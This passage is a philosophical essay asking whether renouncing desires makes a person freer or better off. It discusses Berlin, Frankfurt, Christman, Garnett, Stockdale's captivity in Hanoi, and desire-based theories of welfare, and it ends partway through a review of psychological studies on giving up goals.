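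## Can giving up a desire ever remove a real constraint?

Berlin's conclusion is easiest to accept in cases like the curfew example, where the police would still be there even if the resident lost her wish to sing. But in other cases, a change in what a person wants seems to remove an obstacle. A craving can keep an addict from doing what she has decided to do, a threat only works on someone who minds the penalty, and some people admit only those whose tastes they approve of.

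### Cravings

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). The addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. When his craving leads him to take the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him do it.

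If so, ending the craving removes an obstacle in his way. Similarly, the smoker who drives to the tobacconist could catch her train if her craving disappeared.

It is less clear that she would gain negative liberty. Garnett (2022) argues in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* that desires do not generally constrain action. Someone who prefers apples to oranges can still take an orange. If preferring one thing prevented us from choosing another, we could never have done anything except what we actually did. Garnett allows that a desire could be a constraint if it made the alternative physically impossible, but few cravings are that strong, since most smokers can sit through a long flight without smoking.

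Even an irresistible craving reduces a person's negative liberty only if somebody else caused it. A smoker who took up cigarettes without encouragement is in much the same position as a man who locks himself in and destroys the key, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But if a kidnapper injects a woman with heroin until she cannot refuse it, curing her undoes something that another person did to her. Smokers influenced by cigarette companies fall somewhere in between. Some philosophers would ask only whether a company's actions caused the craving, while others would ask whether the company is morally responsible for it.

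The smoker does gain positive liberty. In the terms of *Wanting Freedom*, she loses an end that she would not endorse on reflection.

But the smoker could also end the conflict by losing the other desire. Suppose that after years of missed trains she stops caring about appointments and decides she is happy as she is. This looks like renunciation again, except that the obstacle is a craving rather than the police. Frankfurt's paper also describes a willing addict, who likes his addiction and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt says that this man takes the drug of his own free will, but that his will is not free, because the craving would make him take it even if he wanted to resist. Like Berlin, Frankfurt asks what would happen if the person wanted something else. By this test, the smoker frees her will by losing the craving but not by accepting it.

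Berlin worried that once we divide a person into a higher self that wants to keep appointments and a lower self that wants to smoke, other people can claim to know what her higher self wants and force her to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some liberals deliberately ignore internal constraints because they think respecting people means taking their choices at face value. The risk that others will coerce her in this way is relatively low for the unwilling smoker, because she says herself which desire she would rather lose.

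### How a desire was formed

John Christman's account of positive liberty is meant to avoid this danger by disregarding what a desire is for. *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (Christman 1991) describes a woman whose culture has taught her never to aspire to anything but serving her husband. She moves to a country full of opportunities, and her abusive husband tells her she can leave whenever she likes. She stays because she still has the desires she was taught. Christman thinks she is unfree even though nobody is stopping her. If she later examined her upbringing and lost the desire to serve, she would become freer.

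He proposes that a desire is a person's own if it meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on how she came to have it.
2. She did not resist that process, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention to it.
3. Her lack of resistance did not come from something that clouds reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she had chosen, with a clear head, to expose herself to it.
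4. Her reflection and the desires that result are minimally rational, which mostly means that they contain no obvious inconsistency.

For Christman, the strength of a desire does not by itself make a person unfree. A sprinter who hears the starting gun cannot help lunging forward, but he would call her unfree only if she also wanted to stop. He says his own desire to sleep is not autonomous, because he would rather go on working and would resist the tiredness if he could. The smoker's craving is not autonomous for the same reason.

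Christman uses these conditions to answer Berlin. He thinks the contented slave seems paradoxical because we suspect that her chains caused her to change her mind. If they did, and she could not have resisted the change, the chains still restrain the desires she formed freely before, and she is no freer. But if someone gives up a desire autonomously and an obstacle to it appears later, the obstacle does not affect her freedom. He compares such an obstacle to the books on his shelf, which are in his way only if he wants to walk where they stand. His example is a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave. Christman says that chaining the door would not affect the monk's freedom of action.

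This seems wrong about negative liberty. The monk is like Locke's man who stays happily in a locked room. Christman mentions that a fire could turn the bookshelf into an obstacle, and a fire in the monastery would make the chains one too. He replies that we could never finish counting the obstacles to every possible desire. But we can compare the monk's situation before and after somebody chains his door without finishing that count, since the chains take away options and add none.

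Christman's conditions also don't exclude everyone who adapts to captivity. A prisoner might read Epictetus, think hard about his arguments, and train himself for years to stop wanting to leave. He understands the process, doesn't resist it, thinks clearly and is consistent. Christman says that freedom cannot increase when a barrier forcefully causes the change in desire, but this prisoner could have refused to train. So the four conditions seem to imply that the walls no longer restrain him, which is the conclusion Berlin thought absurd.

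We can accept that the prisoner's new desires are his own without accepting this conclusion. His old desire to leave was also his own, and he had as much control over his will then as he has now. The training has therefore not given him more positive liberty, and he is still confined to the prison.

### What a threat depends on

Suppose the council tells the resident that if she goes to choir practice, she will spend the next month in prison. The threat keeps her at home because she wants to sing but wants even more to stay out of prison. If she stopped wanting to sing, she would still be doing what the council wanted. But if she stopped minding prison instead, the threat would no longer keep her from going to choir practice.

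Losing her fear looks much more like liberation than losing her interest in music. This is consistent with Pettit's premise that nobody can free herself merely by accommodating an obstructor, because a woman who defies the council by going out to sing is not accommodating it.

But her fearlessness creates a problem for anyone who thinks threats reduce liberty. The threat of prison seems to restrict her because she wants to avoid prison. If the council promised flowers to everyone who broke the curfew, nobody would call that a restriction. Yet if the restriction depends on her dislike of prison, it ends when the dislike does, even though the council has changed nothing. A government could then make its citizens freer by getting them used to the idea of prison, and Berlin's argument applies again.

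Steiner avoids the problem by denying that threats restrict liberty. On his view, she was always free to sing, so losing her fear cannot have restored her freedom.

For Carter, the threat rules out the combination of singing tonight and spending the next month at home. If she stops minding prison, she still can't do both, because the police will still come for her. She may now be willing to sing and serve her month, but she could always have chosen that, so she has gained no new option.

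This answer keeps desire out of the account without implying that threats are harmless. But a council determined to send flowers also closes off a combination, singing and receiving no flowers. Carter can reply that prison closes off vastly more combinations than a bouquet does. That reply works well for prison but less well for blackmail, because posting a single letter may close off very little to the victim, even though the threat to post it controls her life for years.

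Another option is to judge a threat by whether it would deter an ordinary person. When a defendant pleads duress, English courts similarly ask whether a sober person of reasonable firmness might have given in. By this standard, the flowers restrict nobody, but the threat of prison restricts the resident even after she has stopped minding it, because most people still mind.

The ordinary person's wants are a poor guide to unusual fears, though. A neighbour can control someone who is terrified of dogs by threatening to bring round a harmless spaniel. The standard also shifts if enough people's wants change. If a tyrant accustoms the whole country to prison, the ordinary citizen no longer minds it, and the threat of prison no longer counts as a constraint. We could appeal to what people would want if nobody had conditioned them, but we would then have to decide what that is, as Pattanaik and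 Xu had to decide which preferences are reasonable.

### Coercion without a closed door

Garnett thinks that closed options, even in combination, don't fully explain what is wrong with threats. He imagines a man who implants a chip in his victim's heart and can kill the victim by pressing a button. The victim obeys every order for five years. Then the chip fails without either of them noticing, and the victim obeys for five more. In those last five years he could disobey without harm, so no combination of actions is closed to him, but he still does everything out of fear of death. Garnett concludes that he remains unfree in one respect, and that negative liberty requires the absence of both coercion and prevention.

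If that is right, a person can gain one kind of negative liberty by losing a desire, though Garnett doesn't draw this conclusion. Suppose that, a year after the chip fails, the victim stops caring whether he lives. He walks out, nobody stops him, and the coercion is over. If he had done the same while the chip still worked, the coercion would also have ended, but he would have died. The resident faces a milder version. She can go to choir practice uncoerced, but she will then spend a month in a cell, with far fewer options than the curfew left her.

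On Garnett's account, a tyrant who brainwashes his subjects and then repeals every prohibition still leaves them unfree. Berlin's image of open doors could not support that conclusion. In Garnett's second example, the chip is in the victim's brain and changes what he prefers. Garnett argues that this closes no option, just as an ordinary preference closes none, but that it still subjects the victim to somebody else's will. Carter and Kramer also think brainwashing reduces freedom, though Garnett doubts that they can say so while counting only what people are prevented from doing.

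### Stockdale in Hanoi

Stockdale, an American naval pilot, tested Epictetus's advice against much worse threats than a month in prison. In *Courage under Fire*, a speech he gave in London in 1993, he recalls parachuting into North Vietnam in September 1965 and telling himself that he was entering "the world of Epictetus". He had first read the *Enchiridion* as a graduate student at Stanford. He became the senior naval officer among the American prisoners in Hanoi, who eventually numbered more than four hundred.

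The guards got confessions and propaganda broadcasts by binding prisoners with ropes tight enough to stop their circulation. Stockdale gave the other Americans orders in a secret code tapped on the walls. They were not to bow in public, make broadcasts or admit to crimes until the guards had put them through the ropes again. The threat of torture was no longer enough, so the guards had to carry it out. Stockdale quotes Epictetus asking how a judge can stop you from taking the punishment he threatened. The prisoners could now decide what they would take torture for, and they recovered some self-respect.

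This did not free Stockdale from prison, where he spent two years in leg irons and four in solitary confinement. Torture still worked. He says that a professional could reduce a dignified man to a sobbing wreck in minutes and make him blurt out answers, some of them correct. Epictetus could reply that the tongue is part of the body, which he never claimed to control, but the prisoners held themselves responsible for what they said. New arrivals often responded to a neighbour's first whisper by calling themselves traitors and warning him not to talk to them.

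Captors may also be able to change what a prisoner wants. Howie Rutledge, who spent more than four years in solitary, later sent questionnaires to other badly treated prisoners for a master's thesis. Those who had spent less than two years alone thought torture was the most effective way to change a man's behaviour in the long run, while those who had spent longer alone chose isolation. Stockdale agreed with the second group, saying that after three years even a very strong-willed man starts looking for a friend of any nationality or ideology. The survey was small and informal, but it is some evidence against Epictetus's belief that nobody else can affect a person's will.

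Stockdale did not exactly give up his desires, either. On the way to interrogations he whispered to himself "control fear, control guilt", which would have been unnecessary if he had stopped being afraid. He also cared intensely about the other prisoners. In 1969, when he expected interrogators to force him to reveal information that could get some of them killed, he tried to kill himself. He was more like the dieter who walks past the bakery still wanting cake than a sage who has lost interest in everything outside himself. His case suggests that people can sometimes defy a threat, and so escape coercion, while still wanting to avoid the penalty.

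The guards found him in time, and he says that torture as the prisoners had known it ended that night. He later learned that his wife had been in Paris that week, demanding humane treatment for prisoners, and he thought the North Vietnamese could not risk letting him die. Ho Chi Minh had also just died, so there may have been several causes. Whatever the cause, the prisoners gained negative liberty because their captors changed their behavior.

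Stockdale concluded that Epictetus had passed the test "with flying colors". His own story gives some reason for caution. He never mentioned Stoicism to his fellow prisoners through the wall, and many of the men who obeyed his orders under torture had found their own ways to cope.

### Tastes that open doors

In Pettit's hiking example, someone gains the option of joining a friend's hike by being pleasant to him. To adapt the example to a change of taste, suppose the friend will take anyone who enjoys walking but refuses to spend a day with someone who hates it. A woman who hates walking can't join him, but if she learns to love it, she gains that option through a change in what she wants.

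Berlin can accept this. The new taste changes how the friend will respond if she asks, so it removes the obstacle in the same way as persuading a stranger to make room in a carriage. The police enforcing the curfew, by contrast, care only about where the resident goes. (If the friend's refusal was never a restriction on her liberty, as we might say of a refused proposal of marriage, then she has gained an opportunity and not negative liberty.)

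A new taste can also give a person an option she lacked, even if no one was interfering with her before. Someone who learns to like opera gains the ability to enjoy an evening that she could previously only sit through.

The woman in the hiking example acquires a desire, but losing one can have the same effect. In May 1967 Stockdale's captors announced over the prison loudspeakers that prisoners who truly repented could go home before the war ended. If the promise was genuine, a man who gave up his wish to resist could have left. Stockdale forbade his men to accept early release, and says that most of them were relieved. By Kramer's method of counting combinations, repentance would not have added to a prisoner's freedom, provided he was able to repent. He was already free to repent and go home, as Ernest was free to grovel and eat the apple, but he could not keep resisting and go home.

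### Which changes make a person freer?

The table applies the two senses of liberty to these cases.

| Change | Negative liberty | Positive liberty |
|---|---|---|
| An addict loses a craving she disowns | No gain, unless someone else caused the craving and it was irresistible | Gain |
| An addict makes her peace with the craving | No gain | No gain, by Frankfurt's test |
| A wife gives up a desire to serve that others instilled in her | No gain, since she could already leave | Gain |
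| A resident stops minding prison | No new options, but an end to coercion, which Garnett counts | Gain only if she had disowned her fear |
| A woman learns to like walking, so her friend will take her | Gain, if his refusal was a restriction | No gain in itself |
| A prisoner trains himself not to want to leave | No gain | No gain |

Only the prisoner who trains himself clearly gave up a desire because he could not satisfy it. The addict could have had her cigarettes, the wife could have gone on serving her husband, and the resident could have stayed out of prison by obeying. The friend stopped refusing when the woman's taste changed. So a person can become freer by changing what she wants, but these examples give no reason to think she can do it by giving up a desire because she cannot satisfy it.

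## Does the argument also defeat desire-based accounts of welfare?

The curfew resident does not become freer by giving up her evenings out, but she may still benefit. Berlin granted that a man who learns to want only what he can get may become happier or more secure. So his argument does not automatically count against the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare.

Pettit's version of the argument depends on the premise that nobody can make herself free merely by accommodating an obstructor. The corresponding premise about welfare, that nobody can make herself better off in this way, looks false. Suppose two prisoners serve life sentences under the same warden. One has taken up gardening in the yard and rarely thinks about getting out, while the other thinks about little else. The gardener seems better off, although the warden has conceded nothing to him.

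A more modest premise is easier to accept. Even if renunciation does the resident some good, repealing the curfew would do her more. Repeal would also do her more good than having the council keep the curfew and train her to enjoy staying in. A desire theory is mistaken if it implies otherwise, and whether it does depends on how it calculates welfare from satisfied and frustrated wants.

### Four ways to score the curfew

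Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a simple rule that assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. If all the resident's wants are equally strong, each can count as 1 when satisfied and −1 when frustrated. She starts with two satisfied wants and three frustrated ones, so she scores −1. She scores 2 after renunciation and 5 after repeal. By this rule, renunciation benefits her and repeal benefits her twice as much, which is roughly what most people would say.

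Now suppose the council keeps the curfew and conditions her to want all seven activities it permits and nothing else. She has seven satisfied wants and no frustrated ones, so she scores 7, and the council has done more for her than if it had repealed the curfew.

Other rules give other results.

| Scoring rule | At the start | After renunciation | After conditioning | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
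| Satisfied minus frustrated wants | −1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Satisfied wants only | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Frustrated wants only | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of wants satisfied | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repeal never ranks first on its own, because it ranks below conditioning under the first two rules and ties with conditioning and renunciation under the others.

The choice between the first two rules depends on whether a frustrated want is bad in itself or only a missed chance of something good. Chris Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is correspondingly bad if desire satisfaction is good. The answer matters for renunciation because, if missing choir practice is only the absence of a good, the resident gains nothing by ceasing to mind.

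In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Luca Hemmerich (2023) argues that desire theorists must choose a rule for combining desires, and he sets out four candidates. He thinks they face a problem because, under any rule that gives credit for each additional satisfied desire, a person can get a high welfare score by wanting things that were going to happen anyway.

### Counting only frustration

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the philosopher Christoph Fehige argues that having a satisfied preference and not having the preference at all are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this view antifrustrationism. In his best-known example, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Her wish is satisfied, but it is hard to see what good we have done her. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*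 quotes his conclusion: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

The forum post *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* supports the same view by arguing that an interest gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it. Similarly, it is good to keep promises, but nobody improves the world by making hundreds of easy promises in order to keep them.

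Antifrustrationism avoids the most implausible result in the table, because the five pastimes the council has taught the resident to enjoy no longer add to her score. But her score is the same whether the council conditions her, she renounces her evenings out, or the council repeals the curfew.

The larger problem is that someone who wants nothing has the highest possible score, zero. On this view, a long life full of friends, music and good work, with one small wish unfulfilled, ranks below never having lived. Fehige's clause about other things being equal softens this for people who already exist, because satisfying one desire often prevents the frustration of others. But it doesn't change the comparison between that long life and no life at all.

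Plato's *Gorgias* contains an early form of this dispute. When Socrates mentions the view that people who need nothing are happy, Callicles answers that stones and corpses would then be happiest of all. Berlin later made a similar point when he said that the logical end of shedding desires is suicide. Socrates compares the temperate man to someone whose jars are sound and full, and the intemperate man to someone who must keep refilling leaky jars day and night. Callicles prefers the leaky jars because he thinks a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in. He also advises people to let their desires grow as large as they can, and he would have favored the rule that totals satisfactions.

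Terence Irwin suggests in "Socrates the Epicurean?" (1986) that Socrates held what Irwin calls an adaptive account of happiness. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates seems to claim that wisdom is enough for happiness, whatever one's luck. This is puzzling, since keeping one's health and money depends on luck. Irwin resolves the puzzle by taking Socrates to believe that happiness consists in fulfilling one's desires, and that a wise person adjusts his desires to whatever his circumstances allow. If he loses his money, he stops wanting what it would have bought and is as happy as before. Socrates never states this account, but Irwin attributes it to him because his argument needs it.

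Unlike Epictetus's ideal student, Irwin's wise man can want things that others could take away. He can enjoy his dinner parties as long as he stops wanting them when the invitations stop. In the table, his happiness corresponds to the share of wants satisfied, which he keeps at 100%. He therefore has no reason to prefer a town without a curfew, except that adjusting may take some effort. If he adjusts instantly, neither a tyrant nor a liberator can affect his welfare.

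### Parfit's addict

A theory that totals desire fulfilment avoids the conclusion that a life without desires is as good as any other, but Parfit thought it had an equally serious defect. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful, but the desire will become very painful if you do not fulfil it within an hour. He will supply all the drug you need, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

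You would probably rather not become an addict, and would later regret having become one. But these preferences might be quite weak, since the only inconvenience is having to carry the drug with you. Each morning you have a very strong desire for an injection, and you always fulfil it. If we add up all these desires, the injections have made your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, and you can agree with him without thinking that only pleasure matters.

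He considers leaving out any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the morning cravings, but also the desire of someone in agony for the agony to stop. She would prefer not to have that desire, because if she did not dislike the state she was in, it would not be painful. The revised rule thus implies that great pain cannot be bad for her.

Parfit's remedy is to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction and, if he injected you, would still prefer it. The individual cravings aren't counted separately, because you took them into account in forming this overall preference. He also supports the global theory with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is always barely worth living. On the adding rule, the endless life is eventually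 better, because each dull day adds a little more satisfaction, but most people would globally prefer the fifty years.

Suppose the curfew resident's conditioning is incomplete, so that she enjoys the seven permitted pastimes but still wishes the council had left her mind alone. She then resembles the addict, and the global theory implies that conditioning has made her life worse. But a more thorough council would also give her a global preference for the life she now has, and the theory would no longer have that implication.

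Parfit's treatment of conflicting preferences makes this more awkward. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing he would never regret either choice. He suggests that the better evening is the one he would be gladder to have chosen. By that test, a council that made the resident ecstatic about staying in would have given her a better life than one that repealed the curfew and left her mildly pleased.

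Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes an extreme form of this conditioning, a "preference adjustment machine". It deletes all its user's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes her want it to be even.

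A person might object that she wants nobody to interfere with her preferences. Zinke replies that the machine can remove that preference first. Once it has removed her highest-order preferences, which are preferences about her other preferences, it can change the rest without frustrating anything she still wants. Adding more levels of preference therefore does not protect her if the machine starts at the top.

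### Which desires should a person form?

Zinke does not conclude that changing people's desires is always wrong. She imagines a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that teaching won't improve. Her parents might do well to interest her in painting or sport. Later Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and refuse to travel separately, so they cannot both be satisfied unless one of them comes to want what the other wants.

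A rule that fits both cases is to satisfy people's existing desires first, and to change them only when satisfying them is impossible. Under this rule, the parents may steer Ann towards painting, but the council may not condition the resident, because it could repeal the curfew instead. Zinke finds the rule attractive but thinks that someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences has no reason to adopt it. The rule's appeal seems to come from concern for people's autonomy or identity. A utilitarian could still treat it as a rule of thumb, since parents and councils often do harm when they tamper with people's minds. But that would not explain what is wrong with the machine, because the machine never makes a mistake.

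Richard Arneson considers the problem from the point of view of the person who has the desires. His essay "Desire Formation and Human Good" (2006) opens with *Wuthering Heights*, in which Heathcliff's passion for Catherine ruins several lives, including his own, and continues long after her death. If a good life is one with as much fulfilled desire as possible, Heathcliff should have got over her and formed desires that were easier to satisfy.

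That may be sound advice for Heathcliff, but Arneson also imagines being offered a pill that would replace his attachments to his family, his friends and philosophy with a taste for mindless work and television. The pill is free, works immediately, and would give him more fulfilled desires over his lifetime. Another forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, points out that the pill does not deceive him. Robert Nozick's experience machine, by contrast, gives people the illusion of a life they are not living. Arneson would really be watching television and would really like it. If more subjective well-being over a lifetime is always better for a person, he should take the pill.

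Most people would refuse the pill, and their refusal might only reflect their present attachments. Someone who loves her children will not want a pill that would make her stop loving them, whatever it would do for her welfare. But many people would also think that the loss outweighed the gain for a stranger who took it, and their own attachments don't explain that.

Arneson, who has defended an objective account of the good, can offer an explanation. It is better to want things that are worth having, and sensible to choose attainable ones among them. Heathcliff could then have had good reason to move on without having any reason to exchange Catherine for television. Parfit calls such theories "objective list" theories because they hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. His examples of things that might be bad include being manipulated and being deprived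 of liberty. Someone who accepts those two examples can say directly what is wrong with conditioning the resident. But they must also tell her that her life contains evils she does not mind, and defend the list to people who would have written a different one.

### Sen and Elster on utility

Economists and utilitarians have often used the satisfaction of desires to compare how well people live and to decide whom to help. Sen and Elster object that this works against people who have learned to expect little.

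Suppose the residents of one street have stopped wanting evenings out, those of another still resent the curfew, and the council can lift it on only one of the two streets. If welfare is measured by subtracting frustrated wants from satisfied ones, lifting the curfew would raise each resentful resident from −1 to 5 but leave each resigned resident at 2, so the council would help the resentful street. If the resigned street had given up because the police had always treated it more harshly, its residents would lose their claim to relief because they had suffered more.

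Sen often makes this point with examples such as the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the housewife dominated by her husband, who may take pleasure in small mercies because they could not bear to do otherwise. He also cites a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen concludes that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well nourished or can appear in public without shame.

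In an essay on utilitarianism and the origin of wants, later part of *Sour Grapes*, Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should decide what is just if those wants depend on what they could get. He supposes that the Industrial Revolution gave people more but raised their hopes even faster, leaving them more frustrated. A utilitarian would then have to say that it made them worse off. Elster thinks this judgment may be mistaken if people had been content with village life only because they knew of nothing else.

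A desire theorist can answer part of this. The survey recorded what the widows said about their health, not what they wanted, and people who do not complain may still have frustrated desires. A slave who obeys may prefer obeying to a whipping. Where contentment is only apparent, the frustrated desires still exist, and the mistake lies in how they were measured. But some people presumably do lose the desire, and for them the objection stands. It is a stronger objection to using desires to allocate public money than to the claim that a resigned person is better off than a bitter one, which Sen need not deny.

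### Informed and autonomous desires

Many desire theorists respond that not every desire a person has counts. Mark Murphy (1999) describes a remarkable consensus among them that the theory should appeal to the desires someone would have in hypothetical conditions, including better information. This helps with Elster's villagers, who might want a different life if they knew what it was like. It also helps if the council persuades the resident that the choir is terrible when it is quite good.

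Full information helps less if the council has changed her tastes rather than her beliefs. She could listen to a recording of every concert she has missed and still prefer to stay at home. David Sobel has raised a more general doubt about full information. To compare all the lives open to her, the resident would have to know what each would be like from the inside, and Sobel questions whether one mind could hold all that knowledge at once. For example, someone who remembered every concert could not recapture the experience of living contentedly in ignorance of music.

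The philosopher L. W. Sumner adds a condition about where a person's attitudes came from. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he rejects the desire theory and argues that people are well off when they are authentically happy with their lives. Happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous, and it is not autonomous if indoctrination or oppression has shaped the standards by which people judge their lives. A desire theorist can borrow this condition and exclude desires that somebody else instilled.

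Sumner's condition deals with the conditioned resident. He thinks a person's welfare depends on her own view of her life, so a view that the council has installed in her is poor evidence of her welfare, just as a forged signature is poor evidence of consent. This also gives him an answer to Zinke's charge that autonomy is a foreign value, because he doesn't have to claim that autonomy is an additional good.

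But it is unclear how to measure someone's welfare once we have discounted her desires. The contented slave may love her garden only because she is captive. If we ignore that desire, then destroying the garden does her no harm, which is absurd. If we ask instead what she would have wanted in freedom, we judge her life by the preferences of a hypothetical woman who may not like gardens. The condition also fails to exclude the prisoner who reads Epictetus and trains himself, with a clear head, to want less. His contentment is as informed and autonomous as anyone's, so the account implies that he may be as well off as if somebody had released him.

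Alex Voorhoeve proposes looking at what he calls extended preferences, which cover both a person's situation and the kind of evaluator she would like to be. He argues that having the preferences one wants to have is central to human life. This explains why the resident would turn down conditioning even if she knew it would make her content. She would rather be a frustrated singer than a satisfied stay-at-home, and an assessment of her welfare should reflect that. But once the council has conditioned her, she may be delighted with the person she has become, and we have to decide whether to judge her welfare by her earlier or her later extended preferences.

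### Keeping lost desires in the score

Another way to avoid concluding that the council has succeeded is to keep counting desires after people have lost them. The scores change if the resident's old wishes to sing, see films and visit friends still count as frustrated.

| Scoring rule, with lost wants still counted | At the start | After renunciation | After conditioning | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
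| Satisfied minus frustrated wants | −1 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Frustrated wants only | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Repeal now ranks first under both rules, though only narrowly under the first. If there were two more dull but permitted pastimes, the council could condition her to want those as well, and she would score 6 under that rule. Under the second rule, teaching her to love more pastimes does not raise her score at all, and only repeal helps her. So once lost desires stay in the score, antifrustrationism, which seemed the theory most favourable to renunciation, ranks the four outcomes exactly as a count of open options does. The comparison with promises supports keeping lost desires in the score, because forgetting a promise does not fulfil it.

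Parfit's discussion of the dead gives some further support. He imagines a father who wants above all to be a successful parent, and whose children's lives go badly after he dies because of mistakes he made. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, this means the father had a worse life, even though he will never know. If a desire can still count after the person who had it is dead, it would be surprising if it could never count after she had lost it. However, unlike the resident, who changed her mind about the choir, the father never changed his mind about his children.

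People change their minds for good reasons too. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, described a boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. By the time he turns fifty, he hates roller coasters, and it would be ridiculous to say that he still has to ride one for his own good. Ann, who is now happily painting, also seems better off than she would be if she were still failing auditions.

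We could count only the desires that people lost because they could not satisfy them. The man's old desire to ride a roller coaster would then no longer count, but Ann's old desire for a singing career still would, since she gave it up because of her terrible voice. We could narrow the rule again, to desires that people lost because someone else prevented them from satisfying them. That would give the right answer about Ann and the council. But it would make a person's welfare depend on who caused her loss, which is reasonable for liberty but odd for welfare. If a landslide closed the only road to her friends' village, the resident would miss them as much as if the police had closed it.

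The method that worked for Berlin's weights has a similar problem here. If we judge every outcome by the resident's original wants, she scores −1 after renunciation or conditioning and 5 after repeal. If we judge every outcome by the wants the council gave her, she scores 7 in every case. Whichever set we hold fixed, changing her wants does not make her better off. That was the right result for freedom, but for welfare it implies that nobody ever benefits from getting over a disappointment. For example, the prisoner who took up gardening would be no better off than the one who stares at the gate.

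### Are adapted desires any worse than others?

Donald Bruckner and Dale Dorsey think critics have been too quick to distrust desires because they are adaptive. Nearly everyone's desires have adapted to what was available. People fall in love with someone they happened to meet, take up careers that exist where they live, and prefer the food they grew up with. If we discounted every desire with this kind of history, we would have little left by which to judge anyone's welfare.

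In "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), Bruckner argues that people often have good reason to pursue what they have come to prefer through adaptation, as long as they would endorse the preference on reflection. This fits someone who loses the use of her legs, gives up climbing and becomes absorbed in chess. Her interest in chess is her own, even though she developed it by adapting to her loss.

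Dorsey goes further in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), arguing that adaptiveness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to be problematic. The chess player's preference is adaptive, and there is nothing wrong with it. A man who had every opportunity and freely came to want only to be humiliated would have a troubling preference that was not adaptive. If Dorsey is right, the contented slave must trouble us for some reason other than how she became content, perhaps because of what she wants or how her owner treats her.

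Their arguments work well against the view that preferences are suspect merely because they are adapted. They also explain why it seems wrong to tell disabled or poor people that their satisfaction with their lives does not count. But neither gives a desire theorist a reason to rank repealing the curfew above giving up the desire to go out. If the resident thinks carefully about her evenings at home and endorses them, her new preferences are as good a guide to her welfare as her old ones were, and lifting the curfew would not benefit her according to those new preferences.

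A desire theorist might accept this and say that the curfew is unjust for reasons unrelated to her welfare. The council still has no business telling her where to spend her evenings, and she is still unfree to go out. But the theorist then has to separate harm from injustice in cases where most people think they go together. If she sued the council and the court asked how much worse off the curfew now left her, her own lawyer would have to say, on this theory, that it left her no worse off.

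## Do people who give up blocked aims live better and feel freer?

In the thought experiment, the prisoner who takes up gardening seems better off than the one who stares at the gate. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have asked real people how they react when they have to give up an important goal, and compared their answers with their mood and health. Gallup, the polling company, asks people around the world whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives.

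### Letting go and starting again

The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues distinguish two responses to a goal a person cannot reach. She can disengage from it, by withdrawing her effort and commitment, and she can take up a new one. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues measured both tendencies with a questionnaire. Four statements are about letting go, such as "It's easy for me to reduce my effort toward the goal", and six are about finding and starting new goals.

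Disengaging is close to renunciation, but someone who gives up the effort may keep the frustrated desire, as when a person stops auditioning but still wishes she were a singer. Two of the four statements about letting go concern effort and two concern commitment, so a high score suggests, but does not establish, that a person wants the thing less.

The first study covered 115 American undergraduates. Those who let go of blocked goals more easily reported less stress (β = −0.19), fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems (−0.26) and a stronger sense of control over their lives (0.19), but about the same sense of purpose (0.02). β is the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people one standard deviation apart in how easily they let go, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. Taking up new goals was more strongly associated with all four outcomes (−0.30,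 −0.38, 0.40 and 0.49).

In the second study, of 120 younger and older adults, neither tendency predicted mood by itself. Among the older adults, mood was worst in those who let go of goals easily but had trouble finding new ones. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that such people might be better off staying committed to an unattainable goal than having no goal.

The third study compared 20 parents of children in treatment for cancer with 25 parents of healthy children. Among the parents of sick children, those who let go of goals easily were much less depressed (β = −0.46), and so were those who readily took up new goals (−0.54). Among the parents of healthy children, both coefficients were close to zero. The effects are large, but they come from a very small group.

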